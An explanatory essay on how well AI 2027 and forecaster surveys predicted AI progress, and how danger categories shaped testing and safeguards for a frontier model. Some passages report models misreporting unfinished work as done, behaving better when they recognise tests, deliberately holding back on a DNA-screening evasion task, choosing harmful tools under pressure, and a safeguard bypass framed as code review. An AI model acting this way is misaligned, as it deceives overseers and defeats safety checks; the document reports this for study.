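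The multiplier can also convert the scenario's dates into real-world ones. The scenario came out in April 2025, and its year of runaway AI research begins 21 months later, in January 2027. Dividing 21 by the multiplier, 0.65, gives about 32 months, which moves the start to December 2027. By the same method, superintelligence moves from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so their adjusted range was later, from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

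| Measure | Forecast | Result | Pace multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | A rise from 72% to 85% | 74.5% | Well below 1 |
| 80% coding time horizon | Two versions of the curve | Between the two | 1.04 or 0.66 |
| Leading company's yearly revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly above 1 |
| Leading company's value | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 | 0.44 |
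| AI's speed-up of AI research | Steady growth from early 2025 | Similar growth from a lower start | 0.17 |

The time horizon has two multipliers because the graph published in 2025 contained an error. Its curve rose faster than a typical model run in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. Real progress was 1.04 times as fast as the model's curve but only 0.66 times as fast as the published one. The 1.04 multiplier is the better test of the model, but 0.66 is a fairer measure of the forecast that readers saw.

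AI progress matched the model's forecast at the end of 2025, but the forecast curve gets steeper after that. It reaches an 80% horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. AI reached three hours in April. Reaching 120 hours by December would take a doubling every six or seven weeks, about twice as fast as METR's trend, so this forecast is probably too fast. A newer model by the same team gives a horizon of about a year for the same date and scenario, which shows that the scenario is only loosely tied to this measure.

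### How the averaging changes the result

The 65% figure depends on how Lifland and Kokotajlo combined their 15 predictions. The mean is 75% and the median is 84%. They prefer to combine the predictions within each group, such as revenue or computing power, before combining the groups, which gives 58% to 66%.

The difference arises because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which grew roughly as forecast and makes up almost half of a simple average. If those seven were exactly on pace, the other eight must have averaged only 53%. Grouping the predictions makes sense for judging AI's abilities, since computing power is an input rather than an ability, but it can give one or two very uncertain estimates as much weight as seven fairly solid ones.

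The most uncertain estimate is the research speed-up. Second Thoughts argued that this is the most important part of the forecast and that its 17% score matters more than the overall 65%. Kokotajlo replied that the score is low mainly because he and his co-authors had overestimated the speed-up in early 2025. METR's trial, in which AI slowed developers down, came out only after they had published. They now think the speed-up in late 2025 was about what they had assumed for the start of that year. Progress during the year was therefore close to the forecast, but the speed-up itself was still most of a year behind, and its level determines when research takes off.

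In July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note raising their estimate of the overall pace to about 75%, based on a preliminary analysis of newer data. A month later, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70% to 90%. This range isn't directly comparable with the original 65% because it excludes the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025. Excluding the SWE-bench miss raises the average, while excluding the computing predictions, which were mostly on pace, probably lowers it.

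The AI 2027 forecasters named public concern about AI as their biggest error, because the survey they had chosen to track it showed no increase. The scenario's plot for mid-2026 also held up badly. As far as the forecasters know, China has not merged its AI projects into one. They also doubt that Anthropic and OpenAI are as secure as the scenario's fictional company, OpenBrain, is by then, because neither company can keep out current AI agents.

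### Which of the six categories have a grade?

Of the six categories, the published grading includes numbers only for coding. For hacking, Lifland and Kokotajlo wrote that AI seemed very strong at helping people but that its ability to work alone was unclear. They judged the forecast for biological weapons to be on track because OpenAI and Anthropic had moved their models to a higher risk level.

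A reader of the AI Futures Project blog objected, with good reason, that these decisions were precautions rather than proof of a dangerous ability.

Politics, robotics and forecasting have no numerical or qualitative grade, so the 65% figure doesn't apply to the story's robot factories or political manoeuvring.

A scenario that Kokotajlo published in 2021 provides a little evidence about politics. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo expected AI to first beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but it did so in late 2022, and the rise in AI propaganda that he predicted did not happen. Because these errors were in opposite directions, an average score for politics would have hidden them.

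### Agent-1's scores and the AI 2025 survey

*AI 2027* also gives benchmark scores for Agent-1, which OpenBrain finishes in late 2025 and releases in early 2026. The AI 2025 survey asked 421 people to predict scores on the same benchmarks for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the respondents as mostly junior AI professionals, half of whom expected AI to outdo people at every task by 2030.

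| Benchmark | Survey's median forecast | Best score at end of 2025 | Agent-1's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking) | 62% | 82% | 85% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | 80% |
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.3 |

On all three benchmarks, the real score was higher than the survey's forecast and lower than Agent-1's. Hacking was close to the scenario's schedule, since Cybench was essentially saturated by June 2026. Computer use was nearly on schedule too. An Anthropic model from April 2026 scored 79.6% on a corrected version of OSWorld, according to gentic.news. The RE-Bench result is less certain because it covers only five of the seven tasks and comes from Gemini 3 Pro, though Epoch AI thinks other models available at the time might have scored higher.

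An outside review, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), judged the scenario more accurate than its own authors did. It concluded that every prediction for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September. This is too generous, because the best score on SWE-bench Verified was still below the predicted 85% in December.

The survey respondents overestimated some measures and underestimated others. They expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88% by the end of 2025, but it reached 80.9%. Their forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, was almost exactly right, at 40% compared with the best model's 40.7%. They greatly underestimated revenue, expecting OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to bring in a combined $16 billion a year when the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Public concern was much lower than they expected. They forecast that 2% of Americans would name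 advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

Some of the respondents' error on Cybench came from reasoning about companies rather than AI. Many thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of attracting scrutiny.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk levels. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for hacking, 65% for a model's ability to act on its own, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. These forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time, though three questions are far too few to judge skill. A fourth question, about persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI stopped tracking the category.

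### Experts and superforecasters

In a 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters gave probabilities for future AI scores on three tests, one each for maths, general knowledge and reading. The superforecasters, who had less interest in rapid AI progress, made larger errors. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that they gave probabilities of 9%, 7% and 20% to the scores that AI went on to achieve, compared with 21%, 25% and 44% from the experts.

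The Institute has surveyed a larger group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, since 2025. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test based on programming contests, the median expert predicted a top score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years early.

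Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who belongs to the panel, made the broadest comparison in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), which reviewed 18 months of forecasts. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, while AI researchers did somewhat better. Only the heads of AI companies were generally too optimistic. Advances they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

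Todd predicted faster progress than most forecasters but still underestimated it. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but the best model had already scored 40% by the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. Most panellists expected an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, and AI reached it in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined yearly revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and Todd estimates that it had reached $100 billion by July.

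The largest error was in maths. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would first solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by its AI agents, to one of these problems. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Maths isn't one of the six categories, so someone could have forecast everything on the *AI 2027* dashboard correctly without predicting this result.

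Forecasters have also overestimated AI. The panel that predicted the results of Active Site's trial expected about five times as many novices to succeed with AI as actually did. Most of the questions on which forecasters underestimated AI were about benchmarks or revenue, so they provide little evidence of whether forecasters also underestimate AI in physical work.

### How can a scenario be too fast when most forecasters are too slow?

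Actual progress fell between the scenario's forecasts and the surveys'. For the 80% time horizon at the end of 2026, most of the panel expected three hours, while the scenario's model predicted 120 hours. If the real figure were 20 hours, for example, the panel's forecast would be far too low and the scenario's far too high.

The scenario's date also differs in kind from those in most surveys. The story is set in the single year judged most likely, whereas surveys usually report a median, the date by which the forecaster gives an event a 50% chance. The two can be years apart. Suppose someone gives very capable AI a 5% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029, and less in each later year. The most likely year is 2027, but the total passes 50% only in 2029. This person should expect a story set in 2027 to be too early, because they give the event a 75% chance of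 happening later.

The scenario's date was also slightly outdated when it came out. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the writing began, but AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* shows that it had moved to 2028 by publication. Lifland told AXRP that moving the story by a year or two would have taken a lot of work.

Most other forecasters underestimated progress for different reasons. Benchmark progress sped up in 2024, and Todd was unsure in early 2025 whether the faster trend would last, so many of his forecasts were halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how scores grow. If a score doubles at a steady rate, it rises from 10% to 20% in the same time it took to rise from 2% to 4%. Someone who expects the same number of points each year would predict a rise from 10% to only 12% in that time, and their forecasts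 will be too low until the score approaches its maximum.

### The reversal in November 2026

After METR's November assessment of Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI is now making Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times as fast, which they place five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November.

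The size of the lead is debatable. The scenario's formula for overall speed puts Anthropic only a month or two ahead of OpenBrain with a speed-up of 1.7, and gives no lead at the low end of METR's range.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues have moved their forecasts first later, then earlier. Kokotajlo's median for very capable AI went from 2028 at publication to about 2030 in November 2025. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) then moved their dates for automated coding more than a year earlier because coding agents had improved faster than they expected. Lifland and colleagues report that by August, the medians for that milestone ranged from November 2027 for Kokotajlo to January 2030 for Lifland.

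After METR's assessment, all the forecasters in the update expected an AI that could replace a company's whole research staff to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Lifland's median moved about three years earlier in under three months, and METR's assessment was the biggest single reason. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of such a system arriving in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and thinks that people who changed their minds in November should have made much of that change months earlier.

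## How does the choice of categories change what counts as dangerous or advanced?

The choice of categories affects which abilities people test, which requests trigger safeguards, when an AI counts as superhuman, and which advances catch people unprepared. Claude Mythos 5 is a good case for checking these effects. Anthropic launched it on 9 June 2026 with a system card of more than 300 pages, and the US government made the company withdraw it three days later. Fable 5, the public version, is the same model with extra safeguards.

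### Which abilities get tested?

Companies do most of their danger testing on the abilities on their own lists. Anthropic's system card has about 17 pages on automated AI research, 16 on chemical and biological weapons and 12 on hacking, but less than two on simulated influence campaigns. It has no section on robotics or forecasting events. The closest tests are two tasks in the AI research suite: training a four-legged robot, presumably in simulation, and predicting a series of numbers.

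A list of dangers determines only part of what is tested, though. More than 50 pages cover general skills such as maths, law and finance, which have no danger threshold. The longest part, at nearly 120 pages, covers how the model behaves rather than what it can do. Anthropic doesn't sell robots, so it has little commercial reason to test robotics. Outsiders can fill some gaps, as they did when they tested GPT-6 Astra on household tasks.

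### Where does coding end and hacking begin?

The boundary of a category determines which requests a safeguard blocks. Fable 5 runs alongside classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests about hacking, biology and a few other subjects. When a classifier flags a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 usually answers instead. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a coding benchmark, this happened in 20.9% of attempts. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, compared with 88.0% for Mythos 5 without the safeguards. Anthropic gave no separate Fable 5 score for another coding benchmark because the benchmark's central task, rebuilding a program from its compiled version, falls within the hacking category.

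The boundary for biology moved further. Anthropic used to block a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the company was no longer certain this was enough. At launch, Opus 4.8 therefore handled most biology and chemistry requests, including harmless ones. Part of the reason was a gene therapy task in which models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Mythos 5 outperformed specialised protein models, although Anthropic hadn't trained it for the task, and the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

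Anthropic added hacking safeguards to Mythos 5 as a precaution, even though it had put the model in the lower of two hacking tiers. The model didn't have to cross a threshold to get the safeguards, but the category's boundary still determined what they blocked.

### When is an AI superhuman?

Whether a model counts as advanced can depend on whether people judge it by its average attempt or its best one. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, has given 57 skilled people a test in designing sequences of RNA, a molecule related to DNA. Test-takers receive measurements for some sequences and must design new ones that score as high as possible. Mythos 5 took the test eight times. Its average design score was above the 75th percentile of the human scores, and one attempt beat the best human. A forecaster could call this either strong professional performance or superhuman performance.

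The average result better indicates what a user can expect from a single attempt. The best attempt matters more when the user can easily check every result and keep the best one. That is often possible in coding, but checking a biological design usually takes laboratory work.

The superhuman coder milestone in *AI 2027* raises a similar problem. Mythos 5 passed the top human marks on all but one task in Anthropic's AI research suite. On one task it made a program 431 times faster, and Anthropic equates a 300-fold speedup on that task with 40 hours of human work. Yet the company doesn't think the model is close to replacing its researchers. In a sample of 886 everyday uses, Anthropic found 41 in which the model stated an unchecked guess as fact and 16 in which the model reported work as finished or tested when it wasn't. Mythos 5 would therefore rank above human level on a scale based on the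 suite but below it on one based on reliable daily work.

### One model, three verdicts

The table compares Mythos 5's results in the six categories with Anthropic's verdicts, which come from its Responsible Scaling Policy and the Frontier Compliance Framework.

| Category | Result | Anthropic's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified; 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro | Below the threshold for automated AI research |
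| Hacking | Working attacks in 88.4% of trials on known Firefox flaws | Lower of two tiers |
| Biological weapons | 56% on the Virology Capabilities Test; experts averaged 22.1% | Treated as able to help make known weapons; below the threshold for new ones |
| Politics | Met 67.1% and 46.8% of the criteria in two simulated influence campaigns | Below the upper tier for manipulation |
| Robotics | No test of controlling robots in daily tasks | None |
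| Forecasting | No test on future events | None |

Mythos 5 scored 161.3 (95% interval 157.3 to 165.4) on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general capability index, compared with 158.9 for the best version of Mythos Preview. By this measure, Mythos 5 was the company's most capable model but only a modest advance.

The index doesn't show large differences in hacking. In the Firefox test, models had to turn known flaws into working attacks on a part of the browser that lacked some of its usual protections. Mythos 5's success rate was 88.4%, compared with 70.8% for Mythos Preview, and was ten times that of Opus 4.8. But Mythos 5 failed to complete Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated industrial control system, which Mythos Preview had sometimes solved. A single bar for hacking would also obscure these mixed results.

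In the two influence campaign scenarios, Opus 4.8 met 73.3% and 55.1% of the criteria, more than Mythos 5 in both, although Opus 4.8 scores lower on the general index. Mythos 5 was worse at managing its network of fake accounts, which made them easier to detect. Someone who used the general index to decide which model needed closer checks for manipulation would have wrongly chosen Mythos 5.

In biology, a forecaster who followed only the virology test score would have missed a change in Anthropic's risk assessment. Mythos 5 scored 56%, one point below the earlier Mythos Preview, but Anthropic found it much harder than before to rule out that Mythos 5 could replace the experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic's strongest reasons were the gene therapy task, the opinions of expert testers and the exercise in which generalist biologists outperformed specialists.

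The three systems also overlap. Anthropic used its general index as evidence that Mythos 5 was below the AI research threshold, because the model was no further above the long-run trend than Mythos Preview had been. An error in the index could therefore make the category verdict wrong.

### Why did hacking alarm the US government first?

In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander gives three reasons to expect hacking to frighten people before biological weapons do. AI was already improving especially quickly at coding. Hacking needs no laboratory supplies. There are also more hackers than would-be terrorists, so somebody is likely to misuse the ability sooner.

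Alexander expected this to put governments under intense pressure to step in. They would restrict openly available models unless developers could guarantee that nobody could train them to hack. A pause would become harder to win, because no government would want to fall behind China in automated hacking. But biosecurity would benefit, since some rules might already exist by the time AI mastered biological weapons.

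Events in June 2026 fit the first part of this argument. On 12 June, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. In response, Anthropic disabled Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone.

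The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick's letter cited possible use by military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern. Anthropic understood the immediate worry to be a way to bypass the safeguard that stops Fable 5 from finding software flaws. The ability at issue was therefore hacking, although Anthropic's own assessment raised more concern about biology, where it placed the model near the upper threshold.

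The dispute also concerned the boundary between hacking and coding. In a statement quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models*, Anthropic described the bypass as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Programmers make such requests every day, but an attacker could also use the answer to find the flaws. Anthropic said the flaws found this way were minor and that other public models could find them too.

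One case can't establish that hacking was the only reason for the export controls. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the government published neither the order nor its reasons. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, quotes an official who blamed the company's reaction to the government's concerns. But DW reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, which suggests that the concern went beyond one company.

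Anthropic itself had acted in the opposite order, blocking questions about biological weapons long before it added comparable safeguards against hacking. A company trying to prevent the worst possible outcome may start with biology, while a government worried about its rivals may start with hacking.

It is too early to judge whether biosecurity will benefit as Alexander hoped. The letter was the Commerce Department's first use of its power to control emerging technologies under a 2018 law, according to an export control expert cited by The Straits Times. The department might use that power again for biology, but other companies can learn little about what they must do from a private letter to one company. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*, in the Washington Examiner, reports that Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added more safeguards.

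### What do the six categories leave out?

Mathematics is the clearest omission from the dashboard's six bars, even though people noticed AI's advances in it. Mythos 5 scored 99.8% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad at most settings, and 55% on a private set of research-level problems, up from 43% for Mythos Preview. By September, OpenAI's agents had solved a Millennium Prize problem. An ability outside the list can also suddenly affect one on it, as mathematics affected hacking when OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses in cryptography.

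The dashboard also leaves out most of science. Anthropic reports that its protein experts used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold. In one study, 9 of 14 protein targets yielded strong candidates for new drugs. These are the company's own results, and the candidates would need much more work to become medicines. But a forecaster who looked only at biological weapons would see this progress as a danger and miss its value for medicine.

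Deception and awareness of being tested are harder to add as categories because they can distort the scores for all the others. Anthropic used several methods to estimate how often Mythos 5 recognised a test, and three of them agreed only weakly. In another experiment, when researchers suppressed a pattern inside the model associated with behaving differently under observation, the model mentioned being tested less often and misbehaved more. Suppressing two related patterns had weaker effects, so the experiment suggests, but doesn't prove, that some of the model's good behaviour depended on recognising the test.

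Anthropic also checked 2,440 test transcripts for signs that the model was holding back. In two of them, a version with reduced refusal training decided not to try too hard to get dangerous DNA past a supplier's screening. Anthropic couldn't tell whether this made the results worse. Only two transcripts showed this, but they come from a test that helps determine the verdict on biological weapons.

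*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) includes self-replication among the dangerous capabilities. To replicate without help, an AI would have to obtain computing power, copy its own files onto the new machines and keep the copies running. High scores in coding and hacking suggest that it could do some of these steps, but not that it could do all of them in sequence. *AI 2027* includes self-replication in its plot but not on its dashboard.

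Slow social harms don't fit on a list of abilities. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues ranked competition between developers, concentration of power and false information among the five most severe risks. They gave environmental harm, concentration of power, and inequality and unemployment each a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, even if companies and governments took practical precautions. Grey and Segerie add that people may lose skills they leave to AI. These harms depend on how millions of people use AI, and none of them requires an AI to misbehave. Researchers need data on things like jobs and market power to track them, because a test of one model would reveal very little.

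### What does measuring tendencies add?

None of the six categories covers what a model tends to do. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 5,874 tasks about hacking, biology, chemistry and self-replication. In each task, the model has a safe tool and a harmful one. The instructions say that both would do the job, but warn the model not to use the harmful tool and describe the damage it would cause. The safe tool then keeps returning errors while the researchers add pressure, such as a deadline or a shortage of resources.

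The tools are simulated, so a model can choose a dangerous action that it couldn't carry out by itself, and researchers can look for a harmful tendency before the matching ability exists. The propensity score measures how strongly a model tends to choose the harmful tool. Under pressure, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score in the study, 79.0%, and OpenAI's o3 had the lowest. Sehwag and colleagues found that this tendency was largely unrelated to general ability, so a capability index would be a poor substitute for the test.

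o4-mini's score rose from 15.8% to 59.3% when the researchers gave the harmful tools harmless-sounding names, although the tools did the same things and came with the same warnings. The model seems to have relied more on the tools' names than on their consequences. These tasks are artificial, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in real work. A score of 79% therefore doesn't estimate how often a model would cause harm in ordinary use.

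Evidence about how models tend to behave can also change a company's risk rating. The review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* notes that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". Anthropic attributes its greater uncertainty to recent incidents involving models' behaviour in hacking tests. A hacking score would not show whether a model broke the rules to reach its target.

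### Should a list of dangers be short?

People who favour a short list of severe harms can argue that it tells companies in advance which result requires which safeguard, and lets outsiders check whether companies kept their promises. The June withdrawal illustrates what can happen without such clear triggers. Anthropic objected that applying the same standard to everyone would stop all new releases of leading models, and called for a clear process set out in law. The company had an obvious commercial interest in saying so, but other developers had no published standard to follow either.

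Testing capacity is limited too. METR tried an early version of Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's ability. AISI was still testing Fable 5's hacking safeguards when Anthropic released the model. Evaluators would have even less time for each category if the number of categories doubled and staffing stayed the same.

Critics can reply that a short list creates blind spots, because evaluators rarely find dangers they aren't looking for. Mythos 5 became skilled at the gene therapy task without specific training, and Anthropic could respond only because it had tested for that skill. Defenders of short lists can answer that a rise in general ability can prompt a wider search, even if no listed category has reached its threshold. Anthropic's policy already requires a published risk analysis for any model significantly more capable than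 those it has analysed before. But relying on general ability to prompt a search wouldn't catch every danger, since Opus 4.8 did better than Mythos 5 in the influence campaigns despite its lower general ability.

A fixed list also gives developers an incentive to train models specifically to pass the tests. They could teach a model to avoid requests that look dangerous without making it safer when the danger is less obvious. o4-mini's response to the renamed tools shows how such a model could fail, although it isn't evidence that OpenAI trained for the test. Evaluators can make the tests harder to train for by varying the wording and keeping test material private, as Dyno did with its RNA sequences. But developers would still know which subjects the tests cover and could neglect the rest.

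The best compromise is probably to keep the list of mandatory triggers short but test more widely. A result outside the list wouldn't automatically stop a release, but it could show which category to add next. This would take more work than testing the listed dangers alone, but less than setting and defending a threshold for every ability. It would still miss harms that appear only after millions of people start using a model.
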